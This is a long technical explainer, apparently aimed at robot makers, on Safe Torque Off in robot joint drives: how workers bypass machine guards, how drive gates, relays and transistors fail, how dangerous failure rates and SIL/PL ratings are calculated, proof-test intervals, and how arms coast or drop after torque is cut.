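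A safer way to reduce the motive to bypass safeguards is to provide a mode for the work people need to do. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests special control modes, hold-to-run controls and enabling devices. A hold-to-run control moves the machine only while someone keeps it pressed. An enabling device is typically a handheld switch that the operator must hold in a middle position, and the machine stops if they let go or squeeze it hard in fright. Combined with a safety-rated speed limit, such a switch would let an engineer watch a new policy up close without disabling the STO line.

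Managers influence bypassing too. About half of DGUV's respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated bypassing, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. The survey cannot prove that tolerance caused the difference, since dangerous workplaces may also have more lenient managers. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item on the same survey, reports that bypassing causes roughly 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

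When DGUV asked what would prevent bypassing, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, more than any other measure. These include cameras that can tell people from machinery. Such a camera might cause fewer unwanted stops than a light curtain, but if it relies on a learned detector, its maker would first have to show how often it misses a person.

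## How can the gate itself fail?

A stop request that reaches the drive has no effect if the gate drivers can still switch the power transistors when the STO input is off. This happens when part of the gate sticks on, or when power reaches the gate drivers by an unintended path. The power transistors behind the gate can also fail, and the consequences depend on the type of motor.

### Contacts that weld and switches that stick

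Some older drives use a relay to cut the pulse circuit's supply. The relay's contacts can weld together, which keeps the relay closed after its coil loses power. Control Techniques warns that one welded pair of contacts in a three-phase contactor may keep all three pairs closed.

Forced-guided contacts make a welded relay detectable. A rigid link joins the main contacts to an auxiliary contact, which therefore cannot close while a main contact is stuck closed. In the circuit Control Techniques describes, the auxiliary contact is in series with the reset input of the external safety relay. If someone opens a guard door and the drive's relay sticks, the auxiliary contact stays open and nobody can reset the safety relay.

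But blocking the reset does not remove torque, because the stuck relay still supplies the pulse circuit. The motor can therefore run while someone is reaching through the door, so Control Techniques considers an external contactor necessary with this design. Read-back (checking a part's actual state) can reveal a stuck part, but something else has to stop the motor.

Newer drives use transistors as load switches, which have no contacts to weld, but heat or a voltage spike can short a transistor internally so that it conducts permanently. If this happens in the two-channel circuit from Texas Instruments, the other channel can still stop the motor, and the monitoring microcontroller detects the stuck switch with its 200-microsecond tests.

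The microcontroller also checks the receivers that convert the 24-volt STO signals to logic level. If none of the safety controller's test pulses appears at a receiver's output for 4 milliseconds, the microcontroller treats the receiver as stuck and stops the motor. The safety controller therefore has to send about 250 test pulses a second. One that tests its outputs only once a second would keep stopping a robot that has no fault, which might tempt an engineer to disable the check.

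### Supplies that stay alive

After a load switch opens, capacitors keep the gate drivers powered for only milliseconds, but a leak or a second supply can keep the drivers working indefinitely.

On Texas Instruments' board, the 3.3-volt line would float when its load switch opens, because the switch's discharge pin is left unconnected. Two transistors therefore tie the line to ground so that pulses from the processor cannot power it. According to the revision history in its description of the concept, Texas Instruments added the second transistor in September 2021, almost three years after sharing an earlier version with TÜV SÜD for feedback. Until then, one broken transistor could have left the line powered during a stop. That fault would have been easy to miss, because the transistor is not used while the motor runs.

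A line can also lose only part of its voltage. The gate drivers on this board work down to about 2.25 volts, so a leak that holds the line at 2.5 volts keeps them running. A read-back circuit that treated anything below 3 volts as "off" would miss this fault. Texas Instruments sets the read-back threshold at about 2 volts, slightly below the voltage where the gate drivers switch off.

The number of channels a leak can defeat depends on which supplies they cut. Texas Instruments compares several arrangements, including one in which both channels cut the same supply with two switches in series. This is probably easier to add to an existing drive, but a leak behind the two switches bypasses both. If each channel cuts a different supply, as on the assessed board, the same leak defeats only one channel.

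### Why the first hidden fault matters

A stuck channel changes nothing about how the robot behaves. The motor runs normally, and it still stops on request because the other channel works. The table shows what happens in Texas Instruments' circuit when the safety controller switches off both STO inputs:

| Load switch 1 | Load switch 2 | Motor | Feedback to the safety controller |
|---|---|---|---|
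| Works | Works | No torque | Off |
| Stuck on | Works | No torque | Off |
| Works | Stuck on | No torque | Off |
| Stuck on | Stuck on | Can keep running | Running |

The feedback is the same in the first three rows because the board combines both channels into one signal, which reads "off" when either channel is off. During a stop, the safety controller can't detect from this signal that one channel has failed. In the last row, it can detect that its request had no effect, but it needs another way to remove power, such as a battery switch.

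Drives made by ABB compare their two STO channels internally. If the channels' states differ for more than 200 milliseconds, the drive shuts down and reports an "STO hardware failure". It does the same if a user switches only one input, so nobody can overlook a drive mistakenly wired with a single channel.

A comparison like this reveals a stuck channel only when the channels are supposed to switch off. While the motor runs, both are on, so the stuck one looks normal. If nobody requests a stop for a year, the fault can stay hidden that long, and a single further fault in that time is enough to defeat STO. Texas Instruments' tests should find a stuck load switch within a tenth of a second, which leaves far less time for a second fault to occur. Safety standards therefore limit the time between tests.

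An ordinary stop can expose a stuck channel without any special test. Werner and colleagues point out that if a machine uses the same shut-off path for everyday stops, a defect shows up because the motor doesn't stop properly. This works only if nothing else stops the motor at the same moment. If the control system also sets the requested speed to zero, the motor stops whether or not the shut-off path works.

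The same thing can happen on a robot when its stop button both activates STO and tells the policy to freeze. The robot stops every time, even if the gate has failed completely. To test the gate, an engineer has to support the arm, command a small torque, activate STO and check that the torque disappears. With a two-channel drive, the engineer also has to confirm that each channel can remove the torque alone, either by switching the channels separately or by using the drive's diagnostics.

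### What a shorted power transistor does

When a power transistor shorts while the motor is running, the fault is usually obvious at once. According to a fault study that Werner and colleagues describe, the short connects the two sides of the drive's direct-current supply, which blows a fuse or destroys more transistors, and the drive stops working. If this happens during braking, the drive may be unable to continue braking. A transistor that fails open has a milder effect, the loss of some or all of the motor's torque.

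If an upper transistor in one pair and a lower transistor in another both short while STO is active and the motor is at rest, direct current flows through the motor even though the gate is working correctly.

| Motor type | Possible effect of the two shorts |
|---|---|
| Induction | No driving torque |
| Permanent-magnet | One jerk of up to 360° divided by the number of poles |
| Reluctance | One jerk of up to 180° divided by the number of poles |
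| Brushed DC | Continuous rotation |

An induction motor has no permanent magnets. It produces driving torque only when a moving magnetic field induces currents in its rotor, so direct current cannot drive it, because the field it produces stands still. If the rotor is already spinning, this field slows it, and some machines use direct current to brake induction motors.

A permanent-magnet motor jerks because its rotor turns to line up with this stationary field. A reluctance motor does the same because its steel rotor is shaped so that a magnetic field pulls it toward certain orientations.

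### How far a joint can jerk

The number of poles counts both the magnetic north and south poles around the rotor. A motor with 20 poles can jerk by up to 360° / 20 = 18°. The gearbox divides this angle by its ratio. With a 100:1 gearbox, the joint turns by 0.18°, which moves a hand 1 metre from the joint by about 3 millimetres. With a 6:1 gearbox, the joint turns by 3°, and the hand moves about 52 millimetres.

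| Poles | Largest jerk at the motor | Movement at 1 m with a 100:1 gearbox | Movement at 1 m with a 6:1 gearbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 16 mm | 262 mm |
| 20 | 18° | 3 mm | 52 mm |
| 40 | 9° | 1.6 mm | 26 mm |

Designers of legged robots often choose low gear ratios so that the joints give way more easily on impact. A low ratio also makes this jerk longer, although a motor with many poles offsets part of the increase.

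A high gear ratio makes the jerk shorter but more forceful. Suppose the current produces 1 newton-metre of torque at the motor. Ignoring losses, a 100:1 gearbox raises this to 100 newton-metres, which gives a force of 100 newtons at 1 metre from the joint. A 6:1 gearbox would give only 6 newtons at the same distance. Even a 3-millimetre movement at 100 newtons could hurt a finger caught between a robot's hand and a table.

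Werner and colleagues give the example of a milling machine whose operator clamps the cutting tool by hand. Even a slight turn of the motor can injure the operator's fingers, so the machine may need a mechanical brake as well as STO. The same reasoning applies to a robot if someone has to change the tool on its arm while the drives have power.

Such a jerk is unlikely on a robot that works every day. Control Techniques explains that both transistors would have to fail during the same standstill, because a single short shows up as soon as someone tries to run the drive. The company considers the risk significant only for drives that stay disabled for weeks or months. A spare robot left powered on with STO active would be an example. Switching off its main supply removes the risk once the capacitors have discharged.

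### Brushed motors need another switch

STO alone is not enough for a brushed motor, because two shorted transistors can keep it running. Its drive usually has four transistors, an upper and a lower one for each motor wire. The motor can keep running if the upper transistor for one wire and the lower transistor for the other both short. A fuse may not blow, because the motor may draw no more than its normal running current.

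One of these shorts can stay hidden while the motor runs. If the drive would switch on the shorted transistor anyway for that direction, the motor seems to work. When the drive reverses, the short connects the two sides of the supply, and the fuse should blow. The fault would therefore show up quickly in a gripper that opens and closes all day, but it might stay hidden in a motor that nearly always turns the same way. A small pump that only turns one way may have just one transistor, and a short in it makes the pump run continuously.

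Werner and colleagues describe the same problem in large industrial DC drives, which use electronic switches called thyristors. A single cause could damage two thyristors so that they conduct without a trigger pulse, and the motor could then turn even though the drive blocks every pulse. Blocking the pulses through two channels does not prevent this, because both channels act on the same thyristors. For machines that must stay safe after any single fault, Werner and colleagues therefore require an additional way to cut the power, such as a contactor or a circuit breaker in the motor circuit.

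A robot maker can cut power to a brushed gripper motor by putting a relay between the battery and the motor's drive. The relay's contacts can weld shut, so it needs its own read-back to confirm that they have opened. A brushless motor would avoid the problem but would need a more complex drive.

### Causes that can disable both channels

Two channels protect against one broken part, but they help much less if a single cause damages both. On a small joint drive, the channels may be only a few centimetres apart on the same circuit board.

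Excessive heat can damage the STO electronics and "may result in loss of the STO function", according to the *Safety and warning notices* from Nanotec, a maker of compact motor controllers. In a robot joint, the drive is often next to a motor that heats up while it holds a heavy load. Texas Instruments requires a temperature sensor that shuts down the safety-relevant supplies outside the permitted range, but its reference design doesn't include one, so a company that copies the board has to add it.

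Failure rates also depend on temperature. ABB's figures assume the circuit board is at 85 °C only 2.3% of the time. A drive whose board is at that temperature half the time would need a new calculation.

**Overvoltage** can damage both channels at once if they share a supply. Nanotec cannot ensure STO above 60 volts and limits batteries to a rated 48 volts with a tolerance of 20%, which allows up to 57.6 volts. That leaves little room for a robot whose joints return energy to the supply when they brake. If the capacitors on a 48-volt bus add up to 10 millifarads, the energy needed to raise the bus to 60 volts is:

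½ × 0.01 × (60² − 48²) ≈ 6.5 joules

A 5-kilogram arm moving at 1.6 metres per second has about 6.4 joules of kinetic energy. When the arm brakes, the battery normally absorbs the energy the joints return. If someone opens the battery switch during braking, that energy can go only to the capacitors and whatever is still drawing power. Opening a battery switch meant as a backup for STO could therefore raise the voltage beyond the range in which STO is certain to work. A braking resistor, which turns the excess energy into heat, can prevent this.

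The low-voltage supply also needs overvoltage protection. Texas Instruments' circuit runs both channels' logic at 3.3 volts, and the supply must shut down if it exceeds 3.9 volts. If one supply feeds both channels, it needs two independent protection circuits, because a fault in a single circuit could expose both channels to overvoltage.

**Interference** can affect both STO inputs if their wires share a cable. Electronic circuits sometimes rectify high-frequency noise, turning it into a steady voltage that could register as the "on" signal at an input. Control Techniques filters its STO inputs for this reason.

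**Design errors** affect every part that shares the design. Texas Instruments uses different types of load switch in its two channels, so a weakness in one type need not affect the other. But both channels use the same type of input receiver, and an unknown flaw in that chip could make both receivers stick under the same conditions.

ISO 13849-1 addresses common-cause failures with a checklist. Designers score points for measures such as separating the channels, using different technologies and protecting against overvoltage, and a two-channel design needs at least 65 out of 100. ABB scores its drive at 80. The score reflects which precautions the designers took, but it doesn't measure how often one cause will disable both channels.

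### Can a gate have no dangerous failures?

In *Explanation of STO with PFH = 0 / PFD = 0*, the German company NORD claims a dangerous failure rate of exactly zero for its small and medium drives. Customers and experts have questioned the figure, and an earlier version of the German accident insurers' calculation software did not accept it. The current version does, and the testing company TÜV NORD CERT has confirmed NORD's data.

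The figure comes from a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out what each failure would do to the circuit. NORD's engineers looked at single and multiple failures and found none that could power the gate drivers while STO was active.

One possible fault is a short circuit that puts 5 volts on a power transistor's control terminal when the normal 15-volt supply is off. The transistor might not conduct at all. If it did, it would conduct only partly, and another fault that let current through would overheat and destroy it.

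The result depends on the drive's design. In the small and medium models, the 24 volts at the STO input provide all the power for the gate drivers, so the transistors cannot be driven without it. That source is too weak for a larger model, where a separate unit powers the gate drivers and STO only switches off that unit's control voltage. For this model, the analysis did find a dangerous combination, in which several components fail and an oscillating voltage at the 24-volt input lets the unit keep supplying power. NORD estimates that this would happen 0.0058 times per billion hours, or about once in 20 million years of operation.

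Engineers cannot practically check every combination of failures, because a circuit with 100 parts that can each fail in three ways has 300 single failures, about 45,000 pairs and more than 4 million sets of three. They have to argue from the circuit's structure instead, for instance by showing that no source of power remains once the input is off. Such an argument can be very strong, but only if its assumptions hold.

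NORD assumes that neighbouring conductors on the circuit board never short together. It justifies this with wide spacing, limits on interference and a housing that keeps out dust and splashing water. The housing is mandatory, so a robot maker who removed the board from it to fit a narrow joint could no longer rely on NORD's figure of zero. An analysis of component failures also doesn't rule out a mistake in the design itself.

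NORD also notes that the product has succeeded in the market for many years. That is reassuring about common faults, but experience cannot confirm a dangerous failure rate of zero. Even if a million drives ran continuously for ten years and none failed dangerously, this would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.034 per billion hours, which is still almost six times the rate NORD gives for its larger drive.

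ABB's manual gives 0.05 to 0.11 dangerous failures per billion hours, depending on the number of inverter modules. Like NORD, ABB excludes short circuits on the circuit board, but its claim is narrower because it assumes that only one failure occurs at a time. The manual states that "No accumulated failures have been analyzed." This assumption is reasonable as long as the drive detects the first failure before another occurs. Detection relies on a comparison between the two channels that is triggered by a stop, so the figure depends on that comparison and on frequent enough stops.

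Control Techniques claims that its design has no equivalent of a stuck relay and needs no read-back, because a stuck part in the STO interface always disables the drive. One advantage over ABB's approach is that it does not depend on a test that someone could forget or program badly.

Control Techniques' drive still has a failure rate of 0.8 per billion hours, and the company accepts that a "highly unlikely combination of unrevealed faults" could enable the drive. Some single faults in its circuit have no noticeable effect, so they can remain for years while others accumulate, and a drive without read-back cannot detect them. The design's safety therefore depends on how thoroughly the analysis covered combinations of faults. Control Techniques, NORD and ABB analysed different circuits under different assumptions, so Control Techniques' higher figure does not mean its drive is worse than the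 others.

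## How likely is a dangerous failure?

Control Techniques gives a figure of 0.8 dangerous failures per billion hours for its STO circuit, but this covers only one drive in one joint. The safety of someone standing beside a robot also depends on the sensor, the safety controller and often many other drives. Engineers estimate the rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) for the whole chain from the failure rates of its components.

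### From a component to a failure rate

For an electronic part, engineers can use a failure rate directly and count only the dangerous failures. Parts with moving contacts wear out with use, so engineers have to calculate their failure rate from how many switching cycles they last, as Ding and colleagues explain. They usually start from the B10D value, the number of cycles after which 10% of a sample will have failed dangerously.

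Take a contactor with a B10D of 1 million, on a robot that stops five times an hour for 4,000 hours a year. That makes 20,000 cycles a year:

mean time to dangerous failure = B10D / (0.1 × cycles per year) = 1,000,000 / (0.1 × 20,000) = 500 years

The rate is about 228 dangerous failures per billion hours, and it would be ten times higher if the robot stopped 50 times an hour. A policy that repeatedly moves the arm into a light curtain therefore wears out a contactor faster, while a solid-state STO circuit has no contacts to wear out.

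A mean time to dangerous failure of 500 years means that among 500 contactors, all within their service life, about one a year fails dangerously. It does not mean that each contactor lasts 500 years. Schneider Electric's *Basics*, a page from a drive manual, gives an STO function a mean time of 1,400 years but a service life of only 20 years.

### What a second channel adds

With two identical channels, the stop fails if both channels fail separately or if one cause disables both. A simplified form of the calculation in IEC 62061 adds the two possibilities:

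PFH ≈ (1 − β)² × λ² × (1 − DC) × T + β × λ

- λ is the dangerous failure rate of one channel.
- DC is the diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect.
- T is the time until someone tests or replaces the parts.
- β is the share of failures whose cause disables both channels.

The formula assumes that the automatic tests run often enough for a detected fault to be dealt with before the other channel fails. For the contactor above, with T set to 20 years, it gives:

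| Arrangement | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| One contactor | 228 |
| Two contactors, no tests, no common causes | 9.1 |
| Two contactors, no tests, 10% common causes | 30 |
| Two contactors, tests detect 99%, 10% common causes | 23 |
| Two contactors, tests detect 99%, 2% common causes | 4.7 |

Ding and colleagues call the 10% value conservative. At that level, excellent automatic tests only reduce the rate from 30 to 23, because most of the remaining failures disable both channels at once. Reducing the common causes to 2% helps much more. A designer with two channels on one small circuit board may therefore gain more by separating them than by improving the self-test.

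### From PFH to SIL and PL

The total for the chain falls into one of these bands:

| Dangerous failures per billion hours | SIL | PL | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 3 | e | 1,140 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2 | d | 114 years |
| 1,000 to 3,000 | 1 | c | 38 years |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | 1 | b | 11 years |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | None | a | 1.1 years |

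The times assume continuous operation. The upper limit for SIL 3, 100 failures per billion hours, equals 10⁻⁷ per hour. A chain with fewer than 10 failures per billion hours is still rated no higher than SIL 3, because that is the highest level in the machinery standards.

### Why a low PFH does not earn a rating by itself

A circuit whose parts rarely fail can have a low PFH even if a single fault would defeat it. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, therefore also limits a circuit's rating based on two other properties. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults a circuit can have and still work. The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that are harmless or detected by tests.

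Schneider Electric reproduces the limits. For complex parts such as microprocessors, they are:

| Safe failure fraction | Tolerates no fault | Tolerates one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | No rating | SIL 1 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

A stop carried out by one microprocessor with a safe failure fraction of 95% can reach SIL 2 at most, even with a PFH of 5 per billion hours. For simple parts with well-understood failures, most of the limits are one level higher. This helps explain how a simple single-channel STO circuit can qualify for SIL 3.

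A designer can raise a circuit's safe failure fraction without making the robot safer. A circuit with 40 safe failures and 10 undetected dangerous ones per billion hours has a safe failure fraction of 80%. Adding an unreliable part that fails safely 50 times per billion hours raises it to 90%, but the circuit still has 10 undetected dangerous failures, and the robot makes more needless stops.

Ratings also depend on how carefully people designed the system. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) includes software safety and measures against systematic failures among the requirements for a Performance Level. A systematic failure comes from a mistake, such as a wrong specification or a programming error, and recurs whenever the same conditions arise.

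Kollmorgen's *STO (Safe Torque Off)* describes a drive option with STO suited for SIL 2 and PL d. A stop that relies on this option therefore can't reach SIL 3, even if the whole chain's PFH is below 100 dangerous failures per billion hours.

### One chain, with one joint and with thirty

Ding and colleagues quote figures from a Siemens example in which an emergency stop button and a safety controller switch two contactors. Replacing the contactors with one STO drive from Control Techniques gives this chain:

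| Part of the chain | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| Sensing: emergency stop button (Siemens) | 0.906 |
| Evaluation: safety controller with its input and output modules (Siemens) | 5.00 |
| Reaction: one STO drive (Control Techniques) | 0.8 |
| Total | 6.7 |

The total is 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 17,000 years of continuous operation. The values come from different products, so the total illustrates the method and is not a rating for any real robot. Ding and colleagues stress that a valid rating requires failure data for the installed devices.

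The safety controller accounts for three quarters of the total. Even an STO circuit that never failed would lower the total only to 5.9, so for a single joint it hardly matters whether NORD's claim of zero dangerous failures is right.

The choice of standard can matter more. In the original Siemens example with contactors, the total for the same hardware is 7.35 under ISO 13849-1 and 12.4 under IEC 62061. The contactors alone account for 1.45 and 7.30 of those totals. Both totals are well within SIL 3, but a small difference between two products' PFH values means little.

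On a robot with 30 joints, any of which could hurt someone, the stop fails if even one drive keeps its torque:

0.906 + 5.00 + 30 × 0.8 ≈ 30 per billion hours, or 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is still less than a third of the SIL 3 limit, but the drives now account for four fifths of the total, so the choice of drive matters much more. With a drive that has 10 dangerous failures per billion hours, the chain for one joint would total about 16 and still meet SIL 3. Thirty of these drives would bring the total to about 306, well into the SIL 2 band.

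The fault may also affect more than one joint. Control Techniques warns that when several drives share an STO line, a fault in one drive might enable them all, although it considers this highly unlikely.

The button and the controller count only once, because all the joints share them. Someone who added up 30 complete one-joint chains would get 201 dangerous failures per billion hours and wrongly conclude that the robot missed SIL 3. Werner and colleagues describe a similar mistake with drives that offer several safety functions. Adding the functions' PFH values counts the same hardware several times, so manufacturers often publish a combined figure.

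Designers do not always have to add up the failure probabilities of all the joints. Werner and colleagues note that a person at one spot may be exposed to as many as 20 hazardous movements, and that the sum can then miss the required Performance Level. Since the third revision of ISO 13849-1, designers have been able to analyse the hazards from individual machine parts separately. A robot maker might use this to rate each arm on its own, which could improve the rating without making someone within reach of both arms any safer.

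### From one robot to a fleet

For 10,000 robots with 30 joints each, running 4,000 hours a year, the expected number of lost safety functions is:

10,000 × 4,000 × 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.2 a year

A single robot would lose its stop function about once in 8,400 years, so its owner will almost certainly never see it happen. The manufacturer of the fleet, however, has about a 70% chance of at least one such failure in any given year. If the electronics stay powered day and night, parts can also fail while the robots are idle, and the expected number of failures rises to 2.6 a year. A fleet that only just met the SIL 3 limit would average 4 failures a year at 4,000 hours per robot.

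### Why a lost stop is not yet an injury

A robot that has lost its safety function can work normally for months. It injures someone only if a stop is requested during a dangerous movement, every other stop also fails, and the person is within reach and cannot get away.

Some invented figures show how these conditions combine. Suppose a light curtain requests a stop ten times a day, and a fault in the STO function stays hidden for half a year on average. The robot then receives about 1,800 stop requests while STO isn't working. The motion controller also tries to stop the arm each time. If this software stop fails once in 10,000 requests, there is about an 18% chance that it fails while the STO fault is still hidden. If the moving joint is within reach of a person in one in ten of these cases, the whole fleet would injure someone about once in 46 years.

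If the software stop fails once in 100 requests instead, it will almost certainly fail while the STO fault is still hidden. The first such failure would probably reveal the fault, but one in ten of these failures would injure someone, or about one person every eight years across the fleet. The PFH is the same in both cases. People need STO more often when the software stop is less reliable, and losing STO is then more dangerous.

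However, designers should not use low exposure to justify a high PFH. The risk assessment that sets the required Performance Level already takes into account how badly a person could be hurt, how often they are exposed and whether they could avoid the danger. Discounting the PFH for the same reasons would count these factors twice.

### Proof tests

Automatic tests miss some faults. A proof test is a periodic manual test meant to find them. For the two contactors in the earlier example, without automatic tests or common causes, the interval has a large effect:

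| Time between proof tests | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 9.1 |
| 1 year | 0.46 |
| 1 month | 0.04 |

Proof tests do much less about a cause that disables both contactors at once, because the stop is lost immediately.

Notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products under EU law, have recommended testing the safety function of two-channel systems with electromechanical outputs, such as relays, at least once a month if the application requires SIL 3 and at least every 12 months if it requires SIL 2. An STO circuit without moving contacts can go much longer between tests, up to 20 years in some drives if stop requests are frequent. But a robot with such drives can still need the monthly test if a safety relay switches their STO inputs.

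The monthly and yearly intervals come from a recommendation numbered 11.050. *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), a collection by the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery for the new EU Machinery Regulation, does not include it. The notified bodies may still be revising older recommendations, so the omission does not necessarily mean they have abandoned the advice.

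The collection includes a rule for hydraulic injection moulding machines on which opening a guard activates STO. The machine must automatically check the shut-off signal at least once each time the guard opens and closes, and may start another cycle only if it finds no fault. A robot cell with a door that people open many times a day could use the same method.

Werner and colleagues quote the longest acceptable intervals between automatic tests from IEC 61800-5-2 for channels that a drive cannot test without interrupting the work. They use the Categories of ISO 13849-1, which describe a circuit's structure and are unrelated to stop categories. A Category 3 circuit must keep its safety function after any single fault, and a Category 4 circuit must also keep it when undetected faults accumulate.

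| Required rating | Longest interval between automatic tests |
|---|---|
| SIL 2, or PL d in Category 3 | 1 year |
| SIL 3, or PL e in Category 3 | 3 months |
| SIL 3, or PL e in Category 4 | 1 day |

The control system must require these tests so that they don't depend on an operator's memory. If a test is overdue, the system must keep the machine from running until the machine passes.

Manually testing a large fleet takes a lot of labor. If a monthly test takes ten minutes per robot, 10,000 robots need 20,000 hours of work a year. A complete test would probably take longer than ten minutes on a robot with 30 joints and two STO channels per joint, because it has to check 60 channels.

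### Mistakes that PFH does not count

PFH covers random hardware failures, but not an engineer specifying the wrong stop, an installer miswiring a drive or a programmer making a mistake.

In January 2020, the automation company Rockwell Automation warned of such a mistake in its own engineering software. *Studio 5000 Logix Designer V31 and V32 Safety Routines Will Not Execute* (2020) describes a series of steps that could leave two families of safety controllers not running some or all of their safety routines. The steps included compacting the project file and deleting its cached build data. The company called the result a "loss of safety function", although the controllers' hardware and firmware were unaffected.

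The software showed an error when the user tried to download the damaged project to the controller. But the user could still download the project after deleting its safety signature, a code that identifies a version of the safety program. The user could then create a new signature and download the project again without an error, and the safety routines still would not run. A valid signature therefore did not prove that the stop worked, but pressing the stop button and checking the result could have revealed the problem.

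A robot manufacturer that copied such a project to the controllers of 10,000 robots could disable the stop on all of them at once. Random failures at the calculated rate of 1.2 a year would take more than 8,000 years to affect that many robots.

Another notice from the same month concerns two of the company's servo drives. Rockwell Automation's *Kinetix 6200 and 6500 Safe Speed Control Module Unexpected Motion* (2020) describes a rare problem in which a motor that had just come to rest could move briefly when it received a request for Safe Stop 1 or Safe Stop 2. Safe Stop 2 brakes the motor and keeps it under power. The company found the problem in testing and said it did not affect product safety functionality.

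Rockwell Automation advised users to switch the drive's stop category to STO until they could install corrected firmware. This fits the argument for a simple hardware gate, since the problem concerned the more complex stops. But STO lets a moving motor coast, so the workaround could create a new hazard on a machine that needs to brake. Two notices from one manufacturer are too little evidence to estimate how common such problems are.

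Installing or using a drive incorrectly can also invalidate its PFH. Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* warns that water, oil or metal shavings inside the drive may make STO inoperative. A robot that drills metal could meet its calculated PFH in a clean laboratory but not in a workshop where shavings can get into its joints.

### Calculated rates and real failures

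The PFH values in the worked chain are calculated, not measured from failures in working robots. Werner and colleagues base their guidance on testing and certifying products and on advising manufacturers and expert committees, but that experience does not provide a failure rate for drives in use. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a rate for STO.

Accident statistics alone would not settle the question, because most lost stops never injure anyone and an injury may have several causes. Safeguards are probably missing much more often because people bypass them than because hardware fails at random. DGUV's respondents estimated that people had permanently defeated safeguards on 10% of the machines they knew. As a rough comparison, if the same share applied to the 10,000 robots, 1,000 would lack a working safeguard, while 1.2 a year would lose one through random hardware failure.

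A fleet operator could check the calculated rate by recording every proof test and every failed stop. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour would take about 100 million robot-hours without a dangerous failure, or two and a half years for the fleet of 10,000. The tests would have to be good enough to find hidden faults, or the operator would miss failures and wrongly conclude that there had been none.

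## What can still move after torque is cut, and when should the robot brake first?

An STO chain's failure rates are based on whether the motors lose torque, but an arm may still be swinging or just starting to fall when they do. Cutting torque stops the motor from driving the joint, but also from braking it or holding it up.

### Momentum, weight and pressure

How far a joint coasts depends on its speed, inertia and friction. Suppose an arm swings horizontally at 2 radians per second, with an inertia of 5 kilogram square metres and 5 newton-metres of friction:

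deceleration = friction / inertia = 5 / 5 = 1 radian per second²

angle = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 radians, or about 115 degrees

After torque is cut, the arm takes 2 seconds to stop, and a hand 1 metre from the joint travels 2 metres in that time. If the motor braked with 50 newton-metres of torque instead, the arm would stop in about 0.2 seconds and the hand would travel 18 centimetres.

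An arm that moves up and down may not slow down after STO. SEW-Eurodrive's *Restrictions*, a list of limits on the company's safety functions, warns that a motor under a gravity load can speed up. The tip of a uniform arm that pivots freely at one end and starts out horizontal initially accelerates at 1.5 times the acceleration of gravity. In a real joint, friction and the inertia of the gearbox and rotor reduce this acceleration.

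Many designers use springs or counterweights to carry part of an arm's weight, so that a smaller motor can lift it. These can also move the arm after motor torque is cut. Suppose a spring exactly balances an arm with a 10-kilogram tool 1 metre from the joint. If someone removes the tool, the spring exerts about 98 newton-metres more torque than is needed to balance the arm, and the arm swings up unless a brake holds it.

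A load in a gripper may fall or stay put, depending on the gripper. Electric fingers can open when their motor loses torque, and a vacuum gripper lets go once enough air leaks in. A pneumatic gripper has no motor for STO to act on, so it keeps squeezing as long as it has pressure. At 6 bar, a piston 40 millimetres across pushes with about 750 newtons. A person whose hand is caught in such a gripper needs a valve that releases the pressure, but opening that valve would also drop a heavy part onto anyone below. The designer therefore has to choose separate stops for the gripper and the joints.

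### A spinning motor becomes a generator

A permanent-magnet motor generates a voltage whenever it turns, because its magnets move past the windings, and this voltage rises with speed. STO keeps the six transistors off, but beside each one is a diode, which lets current through in one direction only. Current flows through these diodes from the motor to the DC bus when the motor's voltage is higher than the bus voltage.

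Suppose a motor generates a peak of 0.1 volts between two of its wires for every radian per second, and the bus is at 48 volts:

speed at which current starts to flow = 48 / 0.1 = 480 radians per second, or about 4,600 revolutions per minute

Above this speed, the motor slows down as it charges the bus, but below it the motor coasts almost freely, so a designer should not rely on the diodes to stop it.

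A drive can brake such a motor much harder by connecting its three wires together through the transistors, so that the generated voltage pushes a large current through the windings. STO prevents this because it keeps the transistors off. To brake this way during STO, the designer has to add a relay that connects the wires.

The motor also generates voltage if it turns while the robot is switched off. If someone pushes a joint with a 100:1 gearbox at 3 radians per second, the motor turns at 300 radians per second and generates about 30 volts. Some 48-volt drives can work at that voltage, so moving a limp robot's arm quickly could partly power its electronics with the battery removed. A mechanic who has to touch the motor's terminals therefore needs to keep the joint still.

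### Holding brakes

A holding brake keeps a joint in place without power. Springs or permanent magnets clamp the brake shut, and current through a coil releases it. Beckhoff's *Holding brake*, for example, describes motor brakes that open when they receive 24 volts. If the power fails or the brake's wire breaks, the brake closes.

Closing takes time, because the coil's magnetic field has to fade and the parts have to move. Schneider Electric warn that STO disables the drive immediately, while the holding brake takes longer to act. If the delay is 100 milliseconds, a load in free fall drops by:

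½ × 9.81 × 0.1² ≈ 0.049 metres

After these 49 millimetres, the load is moving at about 1 metre per second. If the brake then slows it at 10 metres per second squared, it falls another 48 millimetres before stopping. The total drop is almost 10 centimetres, enough to crush a hand resting on a table under the load. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the load would fall 196 millimetres before braking began, four times as far.

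The controller can prevent this drop by closing the brake while the motor still holds the load, then activating STO. This requires a category 1 stop. If the power fails suddenly, the load still drops until the brake grips.

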